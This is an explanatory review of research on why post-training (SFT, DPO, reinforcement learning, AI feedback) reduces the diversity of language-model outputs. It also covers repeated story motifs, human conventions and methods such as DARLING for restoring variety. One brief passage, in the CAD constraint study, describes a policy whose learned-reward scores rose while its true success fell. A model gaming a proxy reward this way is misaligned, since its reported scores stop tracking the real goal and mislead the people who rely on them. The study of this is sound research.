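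Each model wrote 16 answers to every prompt in 15 tasks, including summaries, programs, mathematics, stories and questions about contested values. Karouzos and colleagues removed Think's written reasoning and compared the final answers by wording, embedding distance, contradictions and Vendi score. For each stage, the table shows where the training signal came from and how much of the base model's embedding distance remained afterwards, averaged over the tasks.

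| Stage | Signal for Think | Diversity left | Signal for Instruct | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | web text and other documents | 100% | the same | 100% |
| SFT | answers written by two AI models | 38% | Think's SFT, then answers from several sources, including three GPT models | 62% |
| DPO | pairs of AI-written answers | 34% | similar pairs, plus pairs that a GPT model had judged | 39% |
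| Reinforcement learning | mainly automatic checks | 38% | the same | 34% |

SFT accounts for Think's entire net loss of variety. QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 wrote the answers in the 2.3 million SFT examples, and Karouzos and colleagues attribute the loss to the similarity of these models' answers. Variety fell on all 15 tasks, and it fell further on easy problems that have one standard method of solution than on harder ones. Think kept 36% of the base model's variety on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 54% on a harder set of geometry problems.

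Instruct's SFT started from the Think checkpoint, which had 38% of the base model's diversity left, and raised this to 62%. SFT on answers from a broader range of sources had restored about 40% of what the earlier SFT removed. DPO then caused the only large loss in Instruct's own training. This is why Karouzos and colleagues describe DPO as Instruct's sharpest drop, even though they report that it lost 38% of the base model's diversity at SFT and 23% at DPO.

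SFT therefore reduced variety in one case and increased it in the other. The two cases differed in both data and starting model, and retraining a collapsed model may restore some variety whatever the data. A cleaner experiment would fine-tune copies of one base model on the same prompts, with answers from one, two or ten teachers.

DPO removed about a tenth of the variety Think still had and more than a third of Instruct's. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to how little variety Think had left before DPO. The two models were also trained on different preference pairs. Think's came from Delta Learning, a method that pairs answers from a stronger and a weaker model and labels the stronger model's as preferred, without a judge reading either. Instruct's also included multi-turn conversations and comparisons judged by a GPT model. Only those judged comparisons are AI feedback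 in the usual sense, and the results don't show how much of Instruct's 23-point loss they caused.

The final stage used a variant of GRPO with no KL penalty on about 105,000 prompts. Karouzos and colleagues describe its rewards as verifiable, though an AI judge may have scored responses to some of the general requests in the data. This stage made Think's outputs slightly more varied, mostly on code and summaries, and Instruct's slightly less varied. On GSM8K alone, it reduced Instruct's diversity by an amount equal to 37% of the base model's, because Instruct put nearly all the probability on one way of solving each problem.

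To test whether reasoning before answering made Think's outputs less varied, the researchers inserted an empty reasoning section so that the model answered immediately. Accuracy fell by 18% on GSM8K and 32% on a programming test. Variety didn't recover, apart from small increases for stories and for instructions with checkable constraints, so the loss of variety was in the model's weights.

All the models generated outputs at a temperature of 0.6, although the recommended temperature for the base model is 1.0. The base model's outputs would have been more varied at that setting, so the table probably understates the losses in diversity.

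### Reinforcement learning on its own

The RL-Zero models kept a median of 94% of the base model's diversity, and at least 71% on every task. This is only limited evidence that reinforcement learning does little harm to diversity, because these models had barely changed in other ways either. They answered 50% to 61% of GSM8K questions correctly, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think. An AI judge preferred their stories to the base model's only about half the time. Think and Instruct won more than 97% of the same comparisons, but their effective number of different stories per prompt, measured by the Vendi score, had fallen from 6.9 to about 2.6. RL-Zero's rewards did not depend on story quality, so they were unlikely to make the stories less varied.

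Rewards made outputs somewhat less varied on the tasks they applied to. The RL-Zero variant trained on programming kept 90% of the base model's variety on code, while the variant trained on general requests kept all of it.

d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, found much larger losses by training and testing models on the same kinds of problem. Their benchmark, ModeBench, contains problems with several correct solutions, such as colouring the points of a network so that no two connected points match. A program checks whether an answer is correct and identifies which solution it is. The measure of variety is the chance that two correct answers use different solutions, or one minus their collision probability. Wrong answers don't count, so variety can't fall merely because the model makes fewer mistakes.

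D'Aliberti and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with three reinforcement learning algorithms on five kinds of problem. Variety fell in 14 of the 15 combinations of algorithm and problem type. Before training, the model solved 73 of 128 Python problems in more than one way. After training with one of the algorithms, that number was as low as 22. The rewards came from a program, with no AI judge or preference labels. Like Sinha and colleagues, they favour the explanation that a solution with a small early lead is sampled more often and therefore gets more updates.

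### Models that vary too much

If SFT reproduces the variety of its data, training a narrow model on examples from many people should make its outputs more varied. Skobelev and colleagues tested this on three large opinion surveys, two American and one international. Each prompt described a demographic group and asked a survey question with fixed options. For each group, they divided the model's collision probability by the respondents', so a ratio above 1 means the model's answers are less varied than people's.

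Before this training, three of the four small instruction-tuned models had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, and the fourth, Qwen3.5-2B, had one close to 1. Once the training data included more than about 3,000 individual human answers, every model's median ratio was within 10% of 1 on every survey.

The researchers repeated the experiment with programs, comparing the structure of the models' code with that of accepted human solutions. The starting ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64. The two Gemma models' code was less varied than the human solutions and the two Qwen models' code was more varied. SFT moved all four models towards the human level.

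SFT can increase or reduce the variety of a model's outputs, depending on whether the model starts out less or more varied than the people it is trained to match. Suppose 80% of people choose one answer and 20% another. Two people chosen at random then agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). If a model gives those answers probabilities of 60% and 40%, two of its outputs match only 52% of the time. The model is more varied than people are, so training it to match them accurately would make its outputs less varied.

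However, small data sets tend to make outputs more uniform. If people are evenly split between two answers, a sample of ten may by chance contain six of one and four of the other. Two answers from a model that copies these proportions match 52% of the time instead of 50%, whichever answer is more common in the sample. This may help explain why the ratio for Qwen3.5-2B first rose to 2.22 on one of the American surveys and returned to about 1 only with more data.

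Skobelev and colleagues also prove that the error in diversity disappears as the fit improves:

$$|C(p)-C(q)|\le\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)}$$

Here C is the collision probability, p is the human distribution and q is the model's. The right-hand side contains the forward KL divergence, which SFT minimises. If the divergence is 0.01, the two collision probabilities differ by at most 0.1. This guarantee is useful for survey questions with a few options but much weaker for stories. Two people almost never write the same story, so a model that repeated itself word for word 10% of the time could satisfy the bound and still be badly collapsed. The theorem also doesn't cover how many examples a good fit requires, which should be far more for stories than for survey answers.

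These results are consistent with Think's large loss of diversity at SFT, since in both cases SFT moved the model towards its training data. The survey data came from tens of thousands of people, while Think's training answers came from two AI models that had already been through post-training. Some of the loss at SFT may therefore have begun in those models' post-training, possibly in its reinforcement learning stages.

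### Numbers, games and poems

In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) studied tasks where a predictable model does badly. They compared the base version of Llama 3.1 with Meta's post-trained version and with three checkpoints of Tulu 3, an open recipe that applies SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning. They tested models with 8 and 70 billion parameters.

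When asked for a random whole number from 0 to 10, the post-trained models strongly favoured 7, the number people also tend to choose. Their answers were at least about ten times as far from an even distribution as the base models' answers. Among the post-trained models, the SFT checkpoint gave the least uneven answers. The base models also chose 7 more often than any other number, so post-training seems to have exaggerated an existing tendency.

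The games give a clearer breakdown by stage. In rock-paper-scissors, the opponent could see the model's move probabilities and always countered the most likely move. In hide and seek, the model chose a hiding place and the opponent searched the most likely one. The table shows the percentage of rounds won minus the percentage lost.

| Model | Rock-paper-scissors, 8B | Rock-paper-scissors, 70B | Hide and seek, 8B | Hide and seek, 70B |
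|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random play | 0 | 0 | 71.4 | 71.4 |
| Base model | −21.6 | −15.0 | 33.8 | 51.0 |
| After SFT | −25.4 | −21.3 | −18.2 | 6.2 |
| After DPO | −34.9 | −34.0 | −50.0 | −30.2 |
| After reinforcement learning | −40.1 | −33.6 | −55.2 | −33.6 |

Even within one recipe, the stage that reduces output variety the most depends on the task. It was SFT in hide and seek and DPO in rock-paper-scissors. The final stage, which used verifiable rewards, added at most about five points to the loss of variety in either game.

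West and Potts asked the 70-billion-parameter base model, Meta's post-trained version and the full Tulu model for four-line poems about coffee, sleep, weather and smartphones. Online workers compared the poems in pairs, judging originality, pleasantness and overall preference separately. The base model wrote the winning poem for originality on all four topics, for overall preference on one, and for pleasantness on none. Across the poems, preference had an average rank correlation of 0.34 with pleasantness and −0.08 with originality.

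West and Potts think this may explain the loss of originality, since post-training rewards what people prefer and people prefer pleasant poems. The evidence is thin because each contest had 15 poems and 60 comparisons, so workers saw each poem about eight times on average, and the main result is based on four winning poems. Originality in a single poem is also different from variety across many. The preference labels for Tulu 3 came from GPT-4o, so the explanation requires those labels to favor pleasant poems as the workers did.

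### Lighthouses and twilight

Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, traced one case of repetition to training data. They gave four current models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute, five slightly different prompts for a story and ran each prompt 1,000 times per model. Of the 20,000 stories, 88.3% contained at least one of 11 words. A lighthouse appeared in 51.2%, a keeper in 48.1% and a character named Elias in 26.5%.

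These words don't come from ordinary fiction. "Elias" occurred 2,428 times per million words in the models' stories and 2.7 times in a collection of contemporary novels. It was also rare in the web text used to pretrain Olmo 3. Hamilton and Mimno then searched Olmo's post-training data, which contained 78,958 stories. Fewer than 4% of them included any of the 11 words, but the share grew from stage to stage:

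| Stage | Stories in the data | Share with any of the 11 words |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 68,674 | 3.0% |
| DPO | 6,876 | 8.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 3,408 | 10.9% |

They conclude from this that a small amount of data can have a disproportionate effect when combined with powerful training algorithms. They speculate that post-training teaches models to avoid copyrighted characters and adult content, which are both common in the other stories, and that models therefore settle on the safest examples.

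The growing share suggests, but doesn't show, that DPO or reinforcement learning made the model write about lighthouses. For DPO, Hamilton and Mimno counted only the preferred answer in each pair. DPO trains the model on the difference between the two answers, so if the rejected stories mentioned lighthouses equally often, the pairs would have done little to make the model write about them.

The 4% figure may also make the result seem harder to explain than it is. About three quarters of the stories came from logs of real chatbot conversations, and many were fan fiction about existing characters, so they were less likely to include a new character named Elias. The more relevant figure for the request "Write a story" is how often lighthouses appear in answers to similarly vague requests, which could be much higher than 4%. A direct test would be to send the same prompts to Olmo's base, SFT,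 DPO and final checkpoints and count the stories that contain lighthouses. This would be cheap, since all 20,000 stories in the study cost $180 to generate.

Poems show the same kind of repetition on a larger scale. In *Language Models are Lazy Poets*, Matthews and Hamilton (2026) combined 15 poetic forms with 248 topics, had language models write the requests, and collected about 1.13 million poems from 16 open models. Every model used the word "light" in more than 40% of its poems. Other habits appeared mainly in one model family. The Gemma models used "plea" in 26% to 53% of their poems, while no other model used it in more than 2%. The Ministral models opened 16.8% of their poems with "in twilight's hush".

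Every model still produced at least 9,817 different pairs of rhyming words in nearby lines. But the most common 1% of pairs made up between 30.7% and 49.8% of all rhymes, compared with 11.9% in a collection of published human poems. Matthews and Hamilton call this "laziness", meaning that the models have learned many rhymes and words but seldom use most of them. They recommend that users ask for something specific or unusual.

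The comparison with human poems exaggerates the difference, because the human collection had 1,442 poems and each model's had roughly 70,000. A larger collection contains many more rare rhyme pairs, so its top 1% includes more pairs and covers a greater share of the rhymes. Sampling 1,442 poems from each model would make the comparison fairer.

"Laziness" also describes the pattern without explaining it. Training that shifted most of a model's probability to a few outputs, and left a little on everything else, would produce these results. SFT, DPO or reinforcement learning could each have caused that shift, and Matthews and Hamilton's data can't distinguish between them because they tested only finished models.

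### How much of the loss comes from AI feedback?

The best evidence that AI feedback reduces diversity comes from DPO with AI-labelled pairs. In Tulu 3, which used GPT-4o labels, DPO lowered the models' game scores by 9.5 to 36.4 points. In Olmo's Instruct version, DPO removed up to 23 points of the base model's diversity, though many of the pairs were made without a judge. Raw diversity also halved between SFT and DPO in the story experiment by Shypula and colleagues.

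Kirk and colleagues found a substantial loss of diversity with human labels too, so part of the effect must come from training on preferences in general. To isolate the AI judge's contribution, researchers would have to train the same model with the same algorithm, once on human labels and once on AI labels, and compare how varied the outputs are. None of these studies did that. The Kempner Institute's *Alignment Reduces Conceptual Diversity of Language Models* describes a study that found less diversity in aligned models than in unaligned ones. It included models trained on human feedback and models trained on AI feedback, but these were existing models that differ in much more than the source of their labels.

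The largest loss in these experiments, 62% for Think, came from SFT on the answers of two AI teachers, with no judge. Developers who replace AI feedback with SFT on one strong model's answers may therefore get less varied outputs. Verifiable rewards caused the losses on ModeBench and most of Instruct's loss on school mathematics at the final stage. These rewards matter less for stories and opinions, where a program can check only things like length or format.

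Prompt format may account for some of the remaining loss of variety. Chat models receive each request inside a template of fixed markers that separate the user's words from the model's, while base models usually receive plain text. *The Price of Format* (2025) links such formatting to diversity collapse. West and Potts gave each model the format it was designed for, so their comparison of base and post-trained models can't separate the effect of training from any effect of the template. The test with Think's empty reasoning section doesn't separate them either, because the rest of the template was still in place.

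## Do the outputs follow human conventions?

A model's answers may vary as much as people's even if its most common answers differ from theirs, so diversity alone does not show whether outputs follow human conventions. Whether they do depends on the convention.

The philosopher David Lewis gave the classic definition of a convention in *Convention* (1969). A regularity in behaviour is a convention in a community if nearly everyone follows it, expects the others to follow it, and prefers to follow it as long as the others do. A different regularity must also have been able to serve the same purpose, and all of this must be common knowledge. Driving on the right in France fits the definition. Driving on the left would work equally well, as it does in Britain, but drivers in France prefer to keep right because the others do.

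Most habits of writing and design meet only part of this definition. For example, people open letters with "Dear" and expect others to do so, and another word would have worked, but opening a letter differently does little harm. These habits fit a looser definition, in which a human convention is a regularity that people in a community follow and expect, where other choices would have been possible.

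A model can match human practice by following the written or unwritten rules of a craft, such as the rule that a sonnet has fourteen lines. It can also do so by making the choice people make most often, or by producing outputs with the same spread as people's choices.

A model can match the most common human choice without matching how varied human choices are. Suppose 100 people write a metaphor about time, and 40 choose a river, 30 a thief, 20 a weaver and 10 a glacier. A model that always writes about a river makes the most common choice every time. But any two of its answers use the same idea, whereas two people chosen at random use the same idea only about 30% of the time (0.4² + 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1²).

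Rewarding agreement with people would favour this model over one that copied the human proportions exactly. This model agrees with a randomly chosen person 40% of the time, while the exact copy would agree only 30% of the time. Such a reward suits choosing which side of the road to drive on, where everyone benefits from doing the same thing, but it is wrong for metaphors.

### A craft rule in engineering design

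Some craft rules are precise enough for a program to check. In computer-aided design (CAD), a part usually begins as a flat sketch made of points, lines and arcs. The designer adds constraints, such as "these two lines are parallel", and dimensions, such as a length. These determine how the sketch changes when someone edits it. If a designer widens a rectangle that has too few constraints, it may become lopsided.

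Engineers therefore want a sketch to be fully constrained, so that no part of it is free to move or change size. A circle, for example, can move in two directions and grow or shrink. Fixing its centre and specifying its diameter removes all three freedoms. Specifying the radius as well makes the circle over-constrained, and if the radius and diameter are inconsistent, the sketch has no solution. This rule has a practical purpose, unlike the choice between left and right, but colleagues also rely on it when they edit one another's sketches.

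Casey, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Constraint Generation with Design Intent in Parametric CAD*, trained a model to add constraints to existing sketches. The feedback came from a constraint solver, the program in Autodesk's CAD software that works out where every line must go, rather than from an AI judge. The experiment therefore shows what happens when training rewards a craft rule that software can check, but not whether an AI judge would have learned such a rule.

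The starting model, Vitruvion, had learned from 2.8 million sketches by human designers. Only 8.27% of these sketches were fully constrained, so the most common human practice differed from the craft rule. The base model followed the common practice, fully constraining only 8.87% of its sketches. For SFT, Casey and colleagues used only human sketches that the solver had approved.

They then tried five ways of learning from the solver's feedback. Expert iteration samples eight answers to each sketch, discards the ones the solver rejects, fine-tunes on the rest and repeats. Iterative DPO builds preference pairs from the same kind of samples. The other three methods, GRPO, REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) and ReMax, are closely related reinforcement learning algorithms. RLOO compares each answer's reward with the average reward of the other answers in its group. ReMax compares it with the reward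 for the answer the model gives when it always picks the most probable token.

For these three algorithms, the reward was the share of fully constrained curves plus the share of fully constrained points, minus 0.25 if solving the constraints shifted the drawing noticeably. An over-constrained or unsolvable sketch got −1. In the table, a success is a fully constrained sketch that is solvable, stable and not over-constrained. The last column shows how many of eight answers to the same sketch differed from the rest.

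| Training | Fully constrained | Success, one attempt | Success, any of eight | Unique answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 8.9% | 8.5% | 20.5% | 65% |
| SFT | 34.2% | 33.3% | 42.6% | 47% |
| Iterative DPO | 64.9% | 59.4% | 68.3% | 53% |
| Expert iteration | 71.7% | 64.1% | 72.6% | 63% |
| ReMax | 79.8% | 62.7% | 65.9% | 36% |
| RLOO | 93.1% | 83.6% | 85.0% | 32% |
| GRPO | 91.6% | 81.5% | 83.4% | 34% |

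Every method that used the solver's feedback beat SFT by a wide margin. However, expert iteration is itself a form of SFT, on the model's own approved answers, and it closed almost two thirds of the gap between SFT and RLOO. Casey and colleagues attribute the rest to reinforcement learning's continued exploration of new answers. Expert iteration and DPO ran for only two rounds, so longer runs might have narrowed the gap.

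The share of unique answers had fallen by half after RLOO and GRPO, but more than half of that drop occurred during SFT. Expert iteration started from the SFT model and restored nearly all the variety. Casey and colleagues don't explain why, but it may be because expert iteration keeps every approved answer among the eight. The model then learns several correct ways to constrain one sketch, while the human data usually have only one.

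How much the lost variety matters depends on the sketch. A designer probably won't care whether a rectangle's width is attached to its top or bottom edge. But if a metal plate has a hole in the middle and someone widens the plate, the hole could stay in the centre or keep its distance from the left edge. Both versions can be fully constrained, and only the designer knows which is right. Casey and colleagues call full constraint a necessary first step towards capturing the designer's intent. The solver can check whether a sketch is fully constrained but not whether it matches that intent, and the designer can't choose between versions if the model offers only one.

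Casey and colleagues also tried a learned reward model, which is closer to an AI judge. They trained it to predict the solver's verdicts and then used PPO to train the policy on its scores. The scores rose steadily while the actual share of fully constrained curves fell. The reward model's training data included too few kinds of failure, and the model stayed fixed as the policy produced combinations of constraints unlike any in that data. PPO may have contributed, since it also failed when the reward came directly from the solver.

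### Tunes that meet a specification

Some of music's craft rules are just as easy to check. In *Do Language Models Need Music Supervision?*, Liu and Tang (2026) trained language models to write short tunes in a text notation. Each request included requirements from up to eight categories, such as key, metre, number of bars, pitch range, final note and form. For example, a tune in AABA form must have four sections, with the first, second and fourth identical and the third different.

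A program read each tune and checked the requirements. The reward was

$$R=0.7\,\bar{s}+0.3\,A$$

where s̄ is the average credit over the requirements and A is 1 if the tune met all of them and 0 otherwise. A tune that met three of four simple requirements got 0.7 × 0.75 = 0.525, and one that met all four got 1. Anything that was not a valid tune got 0, which stopped the model from earning partial credit with fragments.

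Liu and Tang trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO and tested it on 2,180 requests. They compared it with SFT on 12,890 examples from a collection of Irish tunes, each paired with requirements the tune met.

| Training | Requests with every requirement met |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 6.8% |
| SFT on Irish tunes | 34.6% |
| SFT on the model's own approved tunes | 34.2% |
| SFT on Irish tunes, then GRPO | 42.4% |
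| GRPO only | 58.0% |

In Liu and Tang's experiments, SFT before reinforcement learning made the final result worse, unlike in Wang, Wong and Belkin's experiments on general instructions. But Liu and Tang ran each version only once, and the version with SFT did better when they asked it to meet six or seven requirements at a time.

The more important limitation is that a tune can pass all eight checks and still be dull. Liu and Tang say the most likely misuse of their score is to treat it as a measure of quality. The checks also miss habits of phrasing in the Irish tunes that musicians in that tradition would recognise. SFT on the tunes at least exposes the model to those habits, while training only on the checks doesn't reward the model for learning them.

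Even a basic musical rule can be hard to check automatically. A standard method for detecting a tune's key matched the key written on the score for only 75% of 400 human-composed tunes. Relying on detection alone would have penalised the model for writing as people do, so Liu and Tang accepted a tune if the written key was correct and the detected key was either the same or its relative, a key that uses the same notes.

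### What Diplomacy showed about drifting from human play

Rewards can also lead a model to adopt conventions that work well with copies of itself but not with people. The clearest evidence comes from Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for control of Europe. A player's pieces can support a rival's attack, so rivals often gain by cooperating. In the "no-press" version, players can't talk and must infer one another's intentions from their moves.

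In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021), Bakhtin and colleagues trained an agent only through self-play. It reached superhuman strength in a two-player version of the game, but in the seven-player version its strategy was incompatible with those of agents that had learned from human games. The two-player game is purely competitive, so a strong enough strategy works against any opponent, whether or not it follows human habits. With seven players, several different ways of cooperating can each be stable, just as driving on the left or on the right can.

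For example, suppose two players each choose signal A or B, and score 1 if they match. Human players choose A 90% of the time. Two copies of a policy that learn only from each other may settle on B. They would then match each other every time, but either would match a human partner only 10% of the time.

Bakhtin and colleagues addressed the problem in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022). They first trained a model to imitate human games, then added a KL penalty that charged the agent for departing from the imitated play. In the example with two signals, let q be the probability that the partner chooses A, and λ the strength of the penalty. The best policy then has the odds

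$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)}=9\,e^{(2q-1)/\lambda}$$

The 9 comes from humans choosing A nine times as often as B, and the exponential comes from the reward for matching the partner. With λ = 1, two copies that learn from each other can only settle on choosing A about 96% of the time. With λ = 0.1, the penalty is so weak that they can also settle on choosing B more than 99.9% of the time.

In a 200-game tournament with 62 human participants, two versions of the agent using the new method had higher average scores than every other participant who had played more than two games.

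The KL penalty in language-model training has the same mathematical form, but the Diplomacy result carries over only in part. In Diplomacy the penalty pulled the agent towards human play, whereas in language-model training it pulls the policy towards the reference model, which has often learned from answers written by other AI models. If those answers contain too many lighthouses, the penalty helps to keep them there. The penalty would discourage departures from human behaviour only if the reference model were trained on human answers to similar requests.

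The other difference is that a player who breaks a convention in Diplomacy loses support, and eventually games. Some conventions in text work the same way, such as the meanings of words and the layout of a file that another program has to read. But a story with an unusual structure may confuse some readers and delight others, and there is no final score to show whether following human practice more closely would have made it better.

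The penalty also doesn't preserve the spread of human choices. In the example with two signals, people choose A 90% of the time, while the successful policy chooses it 96% of the time. The extra uniformity is an advantage in a coordination game.

### Are models more alike than people are?

Models' answers can also differ from people's in how much they vary. In the study that included the 25-model metaphor test, Jiang and colleagues had more than 70 models answer 100 open-ended requests 50 times each, and analysed 25 of the models in detail. When one model answered the same request repeatedly, the average embedding similarity between its answers was above 0.8 in 79% of cases.

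Different companies' models also gave similar answers. The average similarity between two models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, and was 0.81 for DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o. When asked to describe a set of phone cases, both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our". Two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote the same motto for a self-help page, "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself", though a match between two models from one company is less surprising.

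These similarities are hard to interpret without human answers to the same requests. The lower end of the range between models is about the same as the 0.70 to 0.72 that Schaeffer and colleagues found for answers expressing different ideas. Jiang and colleagues also selected the 50 most similar of 1,250 answers to each request, and these came from about eight models on average. If every model had its own distinctive answers, all 50 would come from one model. Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that 50 answers drawn at random would come from about 22. Nobody knows how many writers the 50 most similar answers would come from if 25 people had written the answers instead.

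Human answers are also becoming difficult to collect. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with online workers, suspected that AI had written most of the submissions, and did not use them as a baseline.

Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, did compare models with people. A later version appeared in the journal PNAS Nexus as *Large language models are homogeneously creative* (2026). For the main comparison in the 2025 version, they chose seven models from seven developers, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral, and recruited 102 people online. Everyone took three standard creativity tests:

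- The Alternative Uses Test asks for creative uses of an everyday object, such as a fork.
- Forward Flow starts from a word such as "candle" and asks for a chain of up to 20 words, each being the next one that comes to mind.
- The Divergent Association Task asks for ten words that are as unrelated as possible.

Wenger and Kenett combined all of a respondent's answers to a prompt into one text, embedded it, and measured the embedding's distance from every other respondent's. They also scored the originality of each respondent's answers using distances between words. In the alternative uses task, for example, the score reflects how far an idea is from the object.

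| Test | Originality, models | Originality, people | Distance between models | Distance between people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternative uses | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.74 |
| Forward Flow | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.84 |
| Unrelated words | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.82 |

Individually, models were about as original as people, and slightly more original on two tests. But the models' answers were much more similar to one another than people's answers were, and shared more words.

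Several checks support the result. The difference remained when Wenger and Kenett reworded the prompt so that models gave alternative uses about as short as people's. When they compared only one-word uses, the distance was 0.71 between models and 0.85 between people. Telling the models to be as bold as possible and promising $200 for the highest score raised the distance between models from 0.46 to 0.58, still well below the human 0.74. Human answers from earlier studies, collected in person before chatbots became common, were about as varied as those of the online participants, so participants secretly using chatbots can't explain much of the result.

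The size of the difference is less certain. If models list more uses than people do, their combined texts may overlap more, which would make their embeddings more similar. The difference was about half as large on the task that required exactly ten words and in the comparison of one-word uses. The reported p-values, some below 10<sup>−50</sup>, also overstate the certainty, because every comparison between models involves the same seven systems. Those systems were released in 2024 or earlier, so newer models could behave differently.

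The tests also reward unusual answers, so they don't show that models vary too little on every task. When most people would give the same answer, models should too. Schaeffer and colleagues use the example of completing "as busy as a", where people would often choose the same word.

### Human conventions or habits of the models?

Models could resemble one another because they all follow a human convention, or because they share habits that people don't have. Comparing the models' most common answers with people's can help distinguish these explanations. If models are exaggerating human conventions, their most common answers should also be the most common among people, whereas answers that come from the models' own habits should be rare among people.

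The river metaphor could be a human convention. Schaeffer and colleagues trace it to the Greek philosopher Heraclitus and point out that frequent river metaphors could reflect either a collapse in diversity or an accurate copy of how people write. The models' choices of numbers from 0 to 10 in West and Potts's study are a clearer case of exaggerating a human preference, because 7 is also people's favourite.

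The name Elias shows the opposite pattern. It is common in the stories that Hamilton and Mimno collected but rare in contemporary novels, which makes it closer to a convention among models than a human one.

Even so, this similarity isn't a convention in Lewis's sense. When a model names a character Elias, the choice doesn't depend on an expectation that other models will do the same, and the model gains nothing if they do. The similarity is better explained by a common source in the models' training.

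Wenger and Kenett measured how far apart the answers were but did not compare which answers were most common in each group, so their results fit either explanation. The models' high originality scores suggest that they were not just listing the most obvious uses of a fork, but many people can think of the same idea even when it is far from the object. Counting how often people gave each of the models' most common answers would help to settle this, and the existing data should be enough.

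### Why would different companies' models agree?

Nobody has established the cause. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026), which compares AI and human legal judgements, lists several possible causes: many developers train on overlapping collections of web text, such as Common Crawl, use similar model designs, train their models to predict the next token, and fine-tune them with overlapping methods. Wenger suspects the training data, according to heise's *AI models less creative than many people, even as a group*. Jiang and colleagues mention shared data suppliers and text written by other models, but leave the question open.

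Wenger and Kenett's comparison of five of Meta's Llama models suggests that a cause common to the whole industry shapes models' answers more than anything specific to one company. The average distance between the Llama models on alternative uses was 0.441, compared with 0.445 between unrelated models. If each company's own data and training methods strongly shaped the answers, the Llama models should have been much more alike than models from different companies. But with so few models, the comparison could easily miss a moderate difference.

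Changes over time don't identify the cause either. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (2026) compares models released since 2023 on the Alternative Uses Test and on Jiang and colleagues' requests, and finds that their answers have become more similar. Qiu and colleagues found the same trend when they measured embedding distances between whole answers, but their sentence-by-sentence measure showed models becoming less similar. Models may be choosing more similar overall subjects while differing more in the details.

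Comparing models before and after post-training would be more informative. If base models from different companies already resemble one another more than people do, web text or the training objective is the likely cause. If the similarity appears only after post-training, the fine-tuning data or the rewards are more likely causes. Researchers would have to allow for the base models' lower quality.

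AI feedback could make models more alike if they share judges, and Tulu 3 and Olmo's Instruct version were both trained partly on GPT models' judgements. If many developers use the same few models to write examples and choose between answers, their own models will tend to acquire the same preferences. Jiang and colleagues found that reward models and AI judges agreed less well with human ratings when people considered the answers about equally good. In such cases, a judge's arbitrary preference could decide which of several good answers becomes the norm. Researchers could test whether sharing a judge makes models more alike by training two unrelated base models with the same judge, training fresh copies with different judges, and comparing how similar each pair becomes.

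## How can a model be trained for quality without losing variety?

Evidence conflicts on whether a stronger KL penalty, which keeps the policy closer to the reference model, makes outputs more varied. On Reddit summaries, Kirk and colleagues found that a stronger penalty made a model's summaries of the same post more alike. In *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Sun, Chai and colleagues (2025) found the opposite on the same task with a newer model. When they raised the penalty coefficient β from 0.05 to 0.075, summaries became more varied but reward-model scores fell. Other methods target variety more directly by changing the reward, the form of the output, the penalty, the preference pairs or the prompt.

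### Multiplying quality by rarity

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, give rarer ideas a larger reward. Their method, DARLING, samples eight answers to a prompt and uses a classifier, trained on human annotations, to decide which answers express the same idea. The new reward is the quality score times the share of the other answers that differ:

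$$r_{\text{new}}(y_i)=r(y_i)\times\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i}d(y_i,y_j)$$

Here n is the number of answers, and d is 1 if two answers express different ideas and 0 otherwise.

Multiplying an answer's quality score by its diversity score gives a bad answer little reward for being unusual. Suppose six of eight metaphors about time use a river, one uses a glacier and one is gibberish, and each answer's diversity score is the share of the other seven that differ from it. A river metaphor with a quality of 0.8 has a diversity score of 0.29, while the gibberish has a quality of 0.2 and a diversity score of 1. Adding the scores ranks the gibberish higher, 1.2 to 1.09, but multiplying them ranks the river metaphor higher, 0.23 to 0.20. Multiplying works only if quality scores are positive. If the gibberish had a quality of −1, replacing it with an equally bad river metaphor would raise the reward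 from −1 to −0.14, because the new answer would differ from only one of the other seven.

For the four metaphors with rewards of 0.8, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.6, training without a KL penalty would settle where r(1 − p) is equal for all of them. That gives shares of 0.35, 0.26, 0.26 and 0.13, which are slightly less even than those inverse probability scaling would produce.

Li and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 real user prompts and used a learned reward model to score quality. They also removed GRPO's usual division by the standard deviation. The first two columns of the table show GPT-4o's judgments, and the last shows the number of distinct ideas in a model's answers to one prompt on NoveltyBench, a set of open-ended requests.

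| Training | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard, creative writing | Distinct ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 31.9 | 7.1 | 5.28 |
| GRPO | 48.7 | 61.1 | 2.08 |
| GRPO without the division | 52.6 | 68.1 | 2.28 |
| Diversity reward with the division | 51.6 | 69.7 | 3.35 |
| DARLING (diversity reward, no division) | 55.2 | 68.8 | 5.49 |

DARLING beats GRPO on both quality and variety, as Li and colleagues emphasise, but most of the quality gain can be had by just removing the division from GRPO. On creative writing, the diversity reward adds almost no further quality. Its effect on variety is much clearer, with the number of distinct ideas rising from 2.28 to 5.49. That comparison somewhat favours DARLING, because its classifier was trained on the same human annotations as the one NoveltyBench uses to count ideas.

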